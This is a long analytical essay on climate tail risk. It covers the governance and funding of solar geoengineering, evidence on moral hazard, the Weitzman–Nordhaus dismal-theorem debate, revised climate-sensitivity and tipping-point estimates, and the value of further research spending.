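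The best-known outdoor project, Harvard University's SCoPEx, planned to release a small amount of particles from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how they spread and reacted. Its first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would only have tested the balloon and its instruments. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous organisations in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected that the team had not consulted people in Sweden and that its advisory committee had no Swedish member. The team suspended the flight within weeks, and Harvard cancelled the project in March 2024 before it had released any particles. Supporters of research can point out that opponents stopped the project at its first step, so research need not lead to deployment. Critics see the episode as a reason to object before a project has gained money and allies.

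ARIA's programme may be harder to stop because it has government money. POST reports that the agency planned its five outdoor experiments under its own governance arrangements, and some experts POST consulted were concerned that no binding international framework covers such research. The UK government says it does not favour deployment, but a later government could reverse that position and would inherit the data and the trained staff.

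Sanborn and Sapinski also looked for signs that private money is building political support for geoengineering. More than half of the 33 foundations and investment groups they identified owe their wealth to the tech industry. Over a quarter of payments from private funders went to groups that promote awareness of geoengineering or advocate for it, some of which explicitly support outdoor experiments. Nearly all of those groups' money came from private sources. This suggests that funders are paying for political support as well as science. Sanborn and Sapinski suggest that tech billionaires want to protect their fortunes from rapid emission cuts, but concede that their data cannot establish anyone's intentions.

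Stardust has a clearer financial interest in geoengineering being used. Its investors have put in 75 million dollars and will probably make money only if governments buy the product, whereas a university can report that a particle is useless and still apply for its next grant. A firm also has reasons to keep its methods secret until it has patents, but outsiders need to see them to judge their safety. David Keith, who worked on SCoPEx, and Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, support geoengineering research, but they argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that the for-profit race is bad for science and for public trust. UNEP's note raises the related concern that commercial incentives could pull research away from the needs of the countries most exposed to climate change.

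### Who would set the temperature

The second problem, which the treaty's organisers consider more fundamental, is who would decide how much to cool the planet. More research on particles would not settle that. The organisers think existing international institutions could not make the decision fairly, because the countries with the most to lose have the least power in them. UNEP and others want to include these countries in discussions about research, but the organisers reply that consultation would not give those countries the power to refuse.

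Uncertainty about regional effects makes a fair arrangement harder still. Climate models consistently project that particles in the stratosphere would lower the average temperature, but for some regions they differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall, according to the introduction to *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Europe collection edited by Lazard (2026). Research could reduce the part of this uncertainty that comes from flaws in the models, but not the part that comes from chaotic variation in the climate. If a country suffered three years of drought after spraying began, it might blame the spraying and demand compensation. The states in charge might blame bad luck, and scientists might be unable to tell who was right.

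A ban also needs international cooperation, but of a simpler kind, because states would have to agree only once, whereas deployment would require them to keep agreeing on a temperature for decades. The organisers cite precedents including the treaties on landmines, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. These show that states can agree to restrict a technology, but agreement doesn't guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it. A country suffering a deadly heatwave might have a stronger motive to break a geoengineering ban than most parties to those treaties have ever had to break theirs.

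The organisers also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for taking a serious risk. They cite recent advisory opinions from three international courts. One, from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, shifts the burden of proof in environmental matters, so that developers would have to show that geoengineering is safe and governable. But the principle is hard to apply when both choices are dangerous. Supporters of research say that geoengineering should be compared with the warming it might prevent. The organisers reject this comparison because they think the danger of warming is a reason to cut emissions, not to add a second danger. That reply works if emission cuts can prevent the warming, but it is weaker for warming that no feasible cut can now prevent.

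### Does the prospect of a cheap fix weaken emission cuts?

Geoengineering could look cheap to a government that finds emission cuts expensive. UNEP estimated in 2023 that cooling the planet by one degree would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, according to *Klimatické inženýrství zatím není řešení, uvedla OSN*, a report by the Czech television channel ČT24. Even $100 billion a year would be only a twentieth of climate finance. The moral hazard worry is that people who hear about geoengineering will do less to cut emissions, even though it may not work.

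Most experiments have not found that learning about geoengineering weakens people's efforts to cut emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested more than 650 people in Germany for *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016). Participants could buy carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, and some of them first read about spraying particles into the stratosphere. Those who had read about it bought more offsets than the others, apparently because they saw the technology as a threat. Because real money was at stake, the result is more convincing than an opinion poll.

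In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (2021), Cherry and colleagues asked Americans how they would vote in a hypothetical carbon tax referendum. Information about geoengineering did not lower support for the tax.

*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), by Andrews, Delton and Kline, reports an experiment in which groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, chose how much to contribute to ordinary mitigation. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected moral hazard, meaning that citizens would stop contributing, and so avoided geoengineering even though using it would have left everyone better off.

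A fourth experiment offers some evidence for the critics' view. *Framing of geoengineering affects support for climate change mitigation* (Raimi and colleagues, 2019) tested different descriptions of geoengineering on Americans. People who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and became less supportive of cutting emissions. Support also fell among those who read that it would be disastrous. Among those who read that it was a small part of a larger answer, support was about the same as in the control group. This may help explain why the other studies found no harm, since they gave balanced accounts of a risky technology rather than promoting it. The effect of research on public opinion could then depend on who describes the technology, and a company looking for customers has reason to describe it favorably.

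All four experiments measured what individuals did or said shortly after reading a text or during a game. Governments and companies largely determine emissions, and they may respond differently. A finance minister who wants to delay an unpopular fuel tax, or an oil company that wants to drill for another decade, could use geoengineering as an argument without believing in it, and experiments on citizens would not detect this.

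Some anecdotal evidence suggests that influential people think in these terms. Sanborn and Sapinski quote Bill Gates, who in 2010 described geoengineering as insurance that could buy 20 or 30 years. They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that the world would need far more energy and would probably have to resort to something like geoengineering as a stopgap. Both men treated a technology that nobody has shown to be safe as a fallback, though neither said that governments should cut emissions more slowly.

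Research could do more harm than good if it led governments to emit even slightly more carbon dioxide. Suppose that a research programme raises the chance of having a usable method by ten percentage points, and that the method would lower peak warming by 0.5 °C. The expected gain is 0.05 °C. Five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1 °C, so extra emissions equal to two and a half years at that rate would cancel the gain. The figures for the programme are invented, and an average understates the value of a method that people would use mainly in the hottest futures. The example still shows that researchers would need to rule out quite small changes in policy, which nobody has measured.

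### Deciding in an emergency

Supporters of research reply that governments may one day consider geoengineering whether or not scientists have studied it. UNEP's 2025 note reports their argument that limited, transparent research is needed to avoid ill-informed or unilateral action. Particles in the stratosphere could start to cool the planet within months, which no other measure could do, so a government facing repeated harvest failures might be tempted to use them.

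Acting without knowledge could make the harm worse. Sanborn and Sapinski cite modelling in which the disruption to monsoons depends on the latitude where the particles enter the stratosphere. A government unaware of this might cool its own territory but damage the rains its neighbours depend on. The neighbours would need their own scientists to object effectively or negotiate a safer plan.

Two African researchers defend geoengineering research in SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* (2026). Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian scientist who leads a study for the Degrees Initiative, says that without research, vulnerable regions may have to accept decisions they are unprepared for. Kwesi Quagraine of the University of Cape Coast warns that if the public comes to believe science has ruled geoengineering out, African research will lose funding while work in richer countries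 continues. Both have a professional interest in such research. African environment ministers, however, have rejected solar geoengineering and called for a non-use mechanism.

It is unclear how likely a sudden deployment is. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. If so, the emergency argument applies mainly to powerful states or coalitions. They would have more time and scientific advice than rogue players, but other countries would find them harder to stop.

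The critics also respond that research can create the danger it is meant to prepare for, since a state with no tested particle or suitable aircraft cannot act quickly, however frightened it is. This objection applies most to work on nozzles, particles and aircraft, which makes spraying easier. It applies much less to studies of how spraying would affect rainfall, or to instruments that could detect someone else's spraying, because these help governments refuse or respond. A funder who took both sides seriously could pay for these studies and instruments and leave out the work that makes spraying easier, although a study that identifies the safest place to spray would also help anyone who wanted to begin.

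### What UNEP concluded in 2026

UNEP's latest judgement is in a May 2026 working paper subtitled *Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution*. UNEP concludes that the feasibility, effectiveness and safety of the methods remain deeply uncertain, and that none is ready for deployment. It also finds that the models rely on idealised assumptions and are poorly equipped to predict real-world outcomes. It says research may continue as a limited scientific inquiry with global oversight, but should not take attention or resources from cutting emissions and adapting.

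People on both sides complained that the paper's title does not match its contents. The treaty's organisers welcomed the verdict but asked why a paper that finds the technology unviable recommends more research, including outdoors. Quagraine thinks the subtitle confuses two claims: that the evidence is too weak to justify deployment, and that it shows the technology cannot work. In his view, the major scientific assessments support only the first. Janos Pasztor, who formerly ran an initiative on governing geoengineering, adds that viability is partly a political judgement.

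The summary of findings fits Quagraine's reading better, because it describes unknowns and unresolved risks and does not claim to show that the methods would fail. It also gives little support for preparing to deploy them now.

UNEP's later report, *Limiting Overshoot*, does not mention solar geoengineering, according to SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on “Inevitable” Overshoot of 1.5°C* (2026). IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose scientists helped write the report, explains that it relies on emission cuts and carbon removal. But removal would work slowly, according to the report. Even if fossil fuel emissions and deforestation stopped today, a century of planting forests and managing them better would lower the temperature by only a tenth of a degree. Optimistic growth in all removal methods would probably lower it by no more than a few tenths of a degree this century.

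SRM360 suspects that the omission was deliberate. The report's figures strengthen the case for asking what else could lower a temperature peak. The report does not address that question, but the IPCC plans to analyse solar geoengineering in reports due by 2029. In 2023, the year it published the expert review *One Atmosphere*, UNEP said that its view of solar geoengineering could change if climate action remained insufficient, ČT24 reported.

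### Bans, passed and proposed

The broadest restriction dates from 2010, when the 193 parties to the UN's biodiversity convention agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis and effective global control. The decision exempts small, controlled scientific studies, but Sanborn and Sapinski doubt that any open-air test qualifies, since nobody can contain particles in the atmosphere. The parties reaffirmed the decision in 2024. The decision is not legally binding, so it is often called a de facto moratorium, and the United States has never joined the convention.

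Mexico announced a ban on experiments in 2023, after an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there. In the United States, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned releasing substances into the air to alter the weather, temperature or sunlight. Some backers of these state laws believe aircraft already secretly spray the public with chemicals, a very different reason from those the academics give. The laws could still stop a properly reviewed experiment.

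Governments have not agreed on anything stronger at the global level. The UN Environment Assembly, where the world's environment ministers meet, has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither. The treaty's organisers credit Pacific island states with blocking one because it was too permissive. Meanwhile, the field is becoming more visible. More than 250 people attended Renaissance Philanthropy's three-day summit in Reykjavik in October 2026, though they remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

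### Why these objections do not cover tipping points

Almost none of these objections apply to research on tipping points. A sensor in the North Atlantic cannot change another country's rainfall, so countries do not need to agree on who controls it. Nor is it a substitute for emission cuts, and evidence that a current is close to collapse is more likely to strengthen the case for cuts than to weaken it. The proposed treaty exempts climate science, so it would allow this work.

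The boundary is less clear where researchers study ways to intervene. Sanborn and Sapinski report that scientists have criticised proposals to refreeze glaciers and sea ice for their cost, their limited effectiveness and the harm they could do to untouched environments under the ice. A critic might therefore welcome a project that measures how fast a glacier is sliding and oppose one that tries to slow it, even if the same organisation pays for both. Early warnings could also be used to demand emergency cooling, but a critic could oppose the cooling and still want the warnings.

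Someone who accepted all the critics' arguments could oppose all spending on geoengineering and still think that research on ice sheets, ocean currents and crop failures is underfunded.

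## How much of the risk still lies in the tail

Whether tail research deserves more money depends partly on how much of the expected harm comes from the worst outcomes. In 2009, Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes could outweigh all the others, no matter how much evidence scientists collect. William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that this holds only under special conditions.

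### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to guarantee a little extra consumption in about two centuries, when climate change may have made everyone poorer. He called his answer the dismal theorem. In a simplified form, it needs four assumptions:

- An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. If consumption falls to a fraction *C* of today's level, an extra unit becomes worth 1/*C*² times as much, so halving consumption makes it four times as valuable. The power of 2 is called the coefficient of risk aversion, and Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value.
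- Each further degree of warming cuts consumption by the same percentage. The size of a loss can then be written as *x*, where *C* = *e*⁻ˣ, and *x* rises steadily with temperature.
- Nobody knows how widely the possible values of *x* are spread. People have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and they cannot rule out a very wide one in advance.
- Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

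The calculation multiplies the probability of each loss by the value of an extra unit after that loss, which is *e*²ˣ, and adds up the results. If *x* followed a bell curve of known width, its probability would shrink roughly like *e* to the power of −*x*², which is faster than *e*²ˣ grows, so the total would be finite.

When the width is unknown, the right probability is an average over bell curves of different widths. The wide ones put more probability in the tail, so the average shrinks only like 1/*x*ᵐ, where *m* increases with how much people know. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the products grow without limit and the total is infinite. The table shows the products for *m* = 10, leaving out constants.

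| Size of loss, *x* | Consumption left | *e*²ˣ ÷ *x*¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 20 | one 500-millionth | 23,000 |

The products shrink until less than 1 per cent of consumption is left, then start to grow. More knowledge moves this turning point further out (to *x* = 50 if *m* = 100) but never removes it. The infinite total therefore comes from futures in which people have far less than they need to survive.

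Weitzman deals with this by adding a floor, a level of consumption below which people die. He derives it from what a society would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending, by analogy with what individuals pay to reduce their own risk of death. Studies of individuals suggest that they value a life at roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption, which puts the floor at 1 per cent of today's consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is 0.1 per cent.

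The total is now finite, but it depends heavily on where the floor is. With the lower floor, Weitzman calculates that people should be willing to give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33 per cent with the higher floor. No climate data could settle which floor is right. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and the result is sensitive to this unknown number even when the total is not infinite.

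### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a discussion draft, Nordhaus (2010) disputes several of the assumptions. If people valued consumption as the theorem requires, they would spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. Real societies accept tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive. Weitzman largely concedes this point, since his floor puts a finite price on catastrophe.

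For the total to be infinite, a fat tail must also be fat enough for the assumed degree of risk aversion. In Nordhaus's version, the probability of having a small amount of consumption *c* is proportional to *c*ᵏ, and the total is infinite only if risk aversion is at least *k* + 1. He estimated *k* from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than 15 per cent, *k* was about 4. Even if *k* were 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the total to be infinite, which is twice the value Weitzman considers plausible.

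This evidence is weaker for the worst cases. For falls of more than 70 per cent, *k* was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. A true value of 1, low enough to make the total infinite with risk aversion of 2, is within two standard errors. Nordhaus acknowledges that his method understates the errors, and the most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia. Each of these countries also collapsed in a world where others could still send food and take in refugees, so we can learn little from the data about a collapse that affects everyone.

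Nordhaus also proposes a limit on climate sensitivity, based on Antarctic ice cores that record temperature and carbon dioxide over the past 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the correlation between the two overstates how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet. It therefore gives an upper bound, of about 11 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggests ruling out anything above 12 °C. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply, and argued that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows enough about the harm at such temperatures to put a useful limit on the loss.

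Nordhaus describes a middle position that fits climate change better than either extreme. Suppose planners are deciding how far from a fault line people must build, first considering only earthquakes that happen once a century and then adding rarer ones. If the safe distance keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, there is no best policy, as in the dismal theorem. In the middle case, the distance grows and then settles, so rare earthquakes matter but planners can still find a best distance. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), the published version of his paper, concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis works.

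### Why the theorem does not choose a budget

Nordhaus points out that the theorem contains no policies. An enormous expected loss is a reason to act only if some action would reduce it. An asteroid too large to deflect could account for most of the expected harm and still have no bearing on what to do.

Weitzman takes his theorem as an argument for more caution about emissions, but says he does not know how much more. He also asks, but does not answer, how the worst outcomes of warming compare with those of the remedies, including geoengineering. Someone who accepts his theorem could therefore spend the next dollar on emission cuts, ocean sensors or research on reflective particles.

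It also cannot rank catastrophes. Weitzman lists biotechnology, pandemics, nuclear weapons and runaway computer systems among the other dangers with no obvious upper limit, and one infinite loss is not larger than another. To argue that climate change is worse than asteroids, he has to compare probabilities. He puts the chance of 20 °C of warming at roughly 1 per cent, about 10,000 times the chance of a large asteroid impact over the same two centuries. His case for giving climate change priority depends on that estimate, and the evidence for it has changed a good deal since 2009.

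### Climate sensitivity: a thinner tail than in 2009

Weitzman started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC cited in 2007. On average, they gave a 5 per cent chance that sensitivity exceeds 7 °C, and he inferred from their tails about a 1 per cent chance that it exceeds 10 °C. He then allowed for carbon that warming might release from permafrost and soils. In the formula 1.2 ÷ (1 − *f*), this carbon adds 0.067 to the feedback *f*, which raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He rounded these down to 10 and 20 °C and called them "unbelievably crude".

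Nordhaus objected to averaging the upper limits. If one survey covers 10 people and another covers 10,000, the average of their margins of error is far wider than the margin for the combined data. Likewise, combining studies that use partly independent evidence should give a narrower range than the average of their separate ranges.

Later assessments combined the evidence in this way. The 2020 reassessment led by Steven Sherwood, a climate scientist in Sydney, put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.7 °C at 5 per cent. The IPCC's sixth assessment, published the following year, gave the same chance of a sensitivity above about 5 °C. Wagner and Weitzman's 2015 figures, already less extreme than Weitzman's from 2009, gave about a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The 2020 reassessment's range implies roughly a 6 per cent chance of exceeding that threshold.

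The value that climate sensitivity has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding has therefore fallen from 7 °C to about 5 °C, or from 11.5 °C to 7 °C with Weitzman's allowance for released carbon. This progress is notable because Open Philanthropy, in the review it drafted in 2013, thought further observation might not be able to reduce the uncertainty much.

Two doubts remain about the size of the tail. James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, and his colleagues argued in 2023 that climate sensitivity is about 4.8 °C, largely because they think the last ice age was colder than others had estimated. Their figure is an outlier, but if it is right, a value near the edge of the IPCC's range is close to the middle of the true one. The assessments also give more information about where the last 5 per cent of probability begins than about how quickly the probabilities shrink beyond that point. The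 dismal theorem depends on how quickly they shrink, and scientists have few observations from which to estimate this.

### Emissions: a larger change, now stalled

In 2009 Weitzman expected greenhouse gases to reach three times their pre-industrial level early next century if trends continued. Carbon Brief reports that emissions have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, down from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015. The UN Environment Programme writes in its summary of its 2026 emissions report, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that solar and wind power have outpaced the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement.

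UNEP's warming forecasts stopped improving in 2026. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3.1 °C a year earlier. About a third of that improvement came from a change in method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The 2026 figure is again 2.8 °C. Projected warming if countries keep their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5 °C to 2.6 °C, partly because UNEP revised past emissions upwards, Daily Sabah reports.

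The same organisation's *Limiting Overshoot* report, published a month earlier, puts warming under current policies at roughly 2.6 °C, according to Carrier Management (2026). The two figures may not conflict, because the headline figure in past editions of the emissions report was the temperature that warming had a 66 per cent chance of staying below, which is higher than the central estimate.

The scenarios for the next IPCC reports reflect the lower expectations by dropping the 8.5-watt pathways. The new top pathway, called "High", assumes that governments roll back their climate policies, so it is not a forecast either. Very high temperatures remain possible if emissions follow that path and the climate proves unusually sensitive.

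The rough calculation in the table below separates the effect of lower emissions from the effect of better knowledge about climate sensitivity. The older belief gives a 15 per cent chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, as Weitzman assumed in 2009. The newer one is a lognormal distribution that roughly matches the IPCC's range. The second row uses SSP2-4.5, whose central forecast of 2.7 °C for 2100 is close to forecasts based on current policies.

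| Chance of eventually passing 6 °C | Older belief about sensitivity | Newer belief |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases triple | 28% | 23% |
| Greenhouse gases level off as in SSP2-4.5 | 7% | 3% |

Lower emissions account for most of the fall from 28 to 3 per cent. The newer estimate of climate sensitivity makes little difference if greenhouse gases triple, because 6 °C is then not far above the central estimate of warming, but it more than halves the remaining risk at the lower concentration. These percentages are chances over centuries at a steady concentration, and the lower concentration is not guaranteed. According to the Mail & Guardian, the programme expects warming to continue after 2100 under current policies.

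### Where the expected harm now lies

With the newer belief and SSP2-4.5, it is possible to calculate how much of the expected harm comes from each part of the tail.

| Eventual warming | Chance | Share of expected harm if harm grows with the square of warming | Share if it grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 °C | 29% | 53% | 65% |
| Above 6 °C | 3% | 11% | 18% |
| Above 8 °C | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% |
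| Above 10 °C | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Total expected harm levels off as rarer outcomes are added, as in Nordhaus's middle position. Warming above 4 °C accounts for more than half of the expected harm, but warming above 10 °C accounts for almost none of it.

The result depends on harm rising smoothly with temperature. If civilisation collapsed at 6 °C, the 3 per cent chance of passing that temperature could account for most of the expected harm. If it collapsed at 3 °C, the worst outcome would lie outside the temperature tail. Most of the remaining disagreement is about possibilities like these.

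### Tipping points

The fall in forecast warming does less to reduce the risk from tipping points with low thresholds. In a 2022 review, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated the threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet at 1.5 °C (range 0.8 to 3 °C) and the threshold for the subpolar gyre at 1.8 °C (range 1.1 to 3.8 °C). If the central estimates are right, warming of 2.8 °C would cross both thresholds, as 4 °C would, and even a peak of 1.8 °C would cross Greenland's.

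Crossing Greenland's temperature threshold might not be final. Nils Bochow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the threshold lies between 1.7 and 2.3 °C, but found in simulations that much of the ice survives if temperatures fall far enough within a few centuries. Ice sheets respond slowly, so the loss depends on how long temperatures stay above the threshold as well as how high they peak. Emission cuts and carbon removal can therefore still help after an overshoot.

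Estimates differ much more for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put its threshold at 4 °C, with a range of 1.4 to 8 °C. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from past sea surface temperatures that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the method is too sensitive to its assumptions and to gaps in the data. Using different versions of the temperature record, they obtained dates from 2050 to 8065.

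Climate models leave it uncertain whether the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that some overturning continued in all 34 models they examined, even under extreme warming, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water to the surface. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that, in simulations extending beyond 2100, the deep northern part of the circulation shut down in 70 per cent of runs with high emissions, 37 per cent with intermediate emissions and 25 per cent with low emissions.

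These results are more compatible than they look, because a weak, shallow circulation can persist after the deep northern part has stopped. The percentages are shares of model runs, not probabilities for the real ocean, because models can all be wrong in the same way. Still, the results suggest that lower emissions reduce the risk a good deal without making it small. ARIA is funding its early warning system because of this uncertainty, and says the world is poorly equipped to predict such changes.

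### Why the harm of 3 °C may matter more than the chance of 6 °C

Even if the amount of warming were known, the damage it would cause would still be uncertain. Weitzman complains that economists choose a formula that fits modest damage at 2 or 3 °C and extend it to much higher temperatures, although almost any formula can fit the low end. Nordhaus agrees that damage estimates are extremely crude. He wrote in 2010 that few studies looked at warming above 2.5 °C and that most covered rich countries.

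Suppose, as an invented example, that civilisation would certainly collapse above 6 °C, and that there is also a 5 per cent chance that 3 °C is enough to cause collapse. With the newer belief and SSP2-4.5, warming has about a 3 per cent chance of eventually passing 6 °C and about a 65 per cent chance of passing 3 °C. The possibility of collapse at 3 °C therefore adds roughly another 3 percentage points, doubling the risk. It accounts for nearly all of the risk before 2100, because warming has about a 30 per cent chance of passing 3 °C by then and almost no chance of passing 6 °C.

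The 5 per cent figure is hard to check because no global civilisation has been through 3 °C of warming. Scientists can constrain climate sensitivity, by contrast, with physical laws and evidence from past climates.

There are good reasons to think 5 per cent is too high. People already live in places whose average temperatures differ by far more than 3 °C, and the economic estimates that Burgess and colleagues cite suggest that most people will still be richer in 2100. If the direct damage is modest, it is less likely to set off wars and mass migration.

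That argument is reassuring only if the direct damage is measured correctly and spread fairly evenly. A 5 per cent average loss could include a region that loses most of its harvest in one year, and models that leave out export bans and wars are not evidence that these are unlikely. Even an optimistic estimate of a 1 per cent chance of collapse at 3 °C implies about a 0.3 per cent chance of such a collapse this century, which is still much larger than the chance of 6 °C by 2100 on the same pathway.

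Extreme warming has become less likely since 2009, mainly because expected emissions are lower. Uncertainty about tipping points and about how societies would cope with 2 to 4 °C of warming has narrowed far less. Warming in that range is now likely enough that a small chance of disaster at 3 °C can contribute more to the total risk than all outcomes above 6 °C combined.

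## What another million dollars of tail research would buy

Scientists still know little about where tipping points lie or how societies would cope with 3 °C of warming. This is a reason to spend more on research only if the extra money would produce useful results, and a field's share of climate spending does not show whether it would.

### The return on the next dollar

In the simplest model of funding, every doubling of an activity's budget adds the same amount of benefit. If the world spends *x* dollars a year on an activity, the benefit is

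*B* × ln(*x*),

where *B* measures how much good the activity can do. The next dollar is worth the slope of that curve, *B* ÷ *x*. If two activities have the same *B* and one has a tenth of the other's budget, its next dollar does ten times as much good.

Philanthropists give 15 billion dollars a year to climate mitigation, about 340 times the 44 million the world spends on solar geoengineering. In this model, the next dollar does more good in geoengineering if its *B* is more than 1/340 of mitigation philanthropy's, meaning that doubling the geoengineering budget would do more than 1/340 as much good as doubling mitigation philanthropy. If we count ARIA's work on tipping points together with geoengineering, the threshold rises to 1/200. Compared with all 2 trillion dollars of climate finance, the threshold for geoengineering alone is about 1/45,000.

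Such low thresholds help explain why some donors look for fields with small budgets. Longview, which advises major philanthropists, uses "neglectedness" as a rule of thumb. Its page *Climate Change* says that climate change as a whole is not neglected relative to Longview's other causes, but that some sub-fields, such as nuclear energy and carbon capture, probably deserve more attention. Both are forms of mitigation, so the rule does not automatically lead donors to tail research.

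The thresholds are weak evidence, partly because they assume that benefit grows with the logarithm of spending. If it grew with the square root instead, and the two fields were equally promising, the next dollar would do about 18 times as much good in the smaller field as in the larger, rather than 340 times.

A field may also need a minimum amount of funding to produce useful results. Suppose a network of ocean sensors needs 30 million dollars a year to detect a change in the North Atlantic, and has 20 million. Another million would buy more sensors, but the network still couldn't detect the change unless other funders supplied the remaining nine million. The logarithmic model doesn't account for this, because it assumes the next dollar is always more valuable in a field with less funding.

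The 1/45,000 threshold has another flaw, because most of the 2 trillion dollars is commercial or household money that nobody can redirect to research. Donors and research agencies can choose where their money goes, but their best alternative may be an overlooked kind of mitigation rather than the average project. According to the summary of a *Funder Learning Series* session, contrails, the thin clouds that aircraft leave behind, cause about as much warming as 33 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the air, and small changes to flight paths could cheaply prevent most of them. If that is right, preventing contrails is a strong alternative to tail research for the next million dollars.

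Above all, *B* has to be estimated outside the model. In this model, a fixed budget does the most good when each activity's share is proportional to its *B*, so anyone who calls a share too small is already guessing at *B*. A better guess requires working out what the research would change.

### When a warning is worth paying for

Research on a tipping point helps by changing decisions, so a study's value is the probability that it changes a decision multiplied by the gain if it does. Economists call this the value of information.

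Suppose an ocean current has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing within a few decades, and preparing in time would avoid 100 billion dollars of damage. A warning system would detect 80 per cent of collapses but also raise a false alarm in 20 per cent of cases where no collapse was coming. The system's value depends on how much it costs to prepare.

| Cost of preparing, billion dollars | Best choice without the system | Expected gain without it | Expected gain with it | Value of the system |
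|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prepare | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | Prepare | 5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | Either | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 20 | Do nothing | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 50 | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If preparing costs 20 billion, doing so without a warning loses money on average, because a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 billion is worth only 10 billion. With the warning system, a government gains 80 billion from each collapse it prepares for and wastes 20 billion on each false alarm. The average gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × 80 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 20, or 2.8 billion.

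The warning system is worthless at both ends of the table. If preparing is free, the government should prepare with or without an alarm, as *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) points out in its review of early warning methods. If preparing costs 50 billion, the government should ignore the alarm, since only 31 per cent of alarms would precede a collapse. False alarms matter as much as missed collapses. If the system raised false alarms in 40 per cent of cases instead of 20, it would be worth nothing to a government that had to pay 20 billion to prepare.

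Nobody knows the false alarm rate for a real ocean current. Most early-warning methods look for "critical slowing down", in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. In a simple model, each year's departure from normal is a fraction φ of the previous year's, plus random noise. Half of a disturbance disappears within a year if φ is 0.5, but this takes between six and seven years if φ is 0.9. When φ reaches 1, the system stops recovering.

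An estimate of φ from fifty yearly measurements has a standard error of about 0.1, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between one half-century and the next could easily be chance. Measuring more often helps less than measuring for longer, because disturbances take years to fade and only a longer record contains more of them. A few years of data from new sensors would therefore do more to improve physical models than to reveal this kind of trend.

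Global Tipping Points (2023) cites a review of 33 studies that looked for warning signs in real climate data; 22 found signs, 1 did not and 9 had mixed results. The count does not measure how often a collapse follows such signs. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that testing a method only on systems that did tip makes it look more reliable than it is. They also say there is no generally accepted way to calculate the probability that the method's assumptions hold.

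### What ARIA's system would have to achieve

ARIA's programme on tipping points has a budget of £114 million. It breaks even if it has a 0.1 per cent chance of averting a loss of £114 billion, about 4 per cent of Britain's annual output. A loss that large is plausible. *Towards an early warning system for climate tipping points* (Bale and Bohndiek, 2024), the programme's founding document, cites an estimate that dieback of the Amazon forest could cause economic damage roughly equal to a full year of British output.

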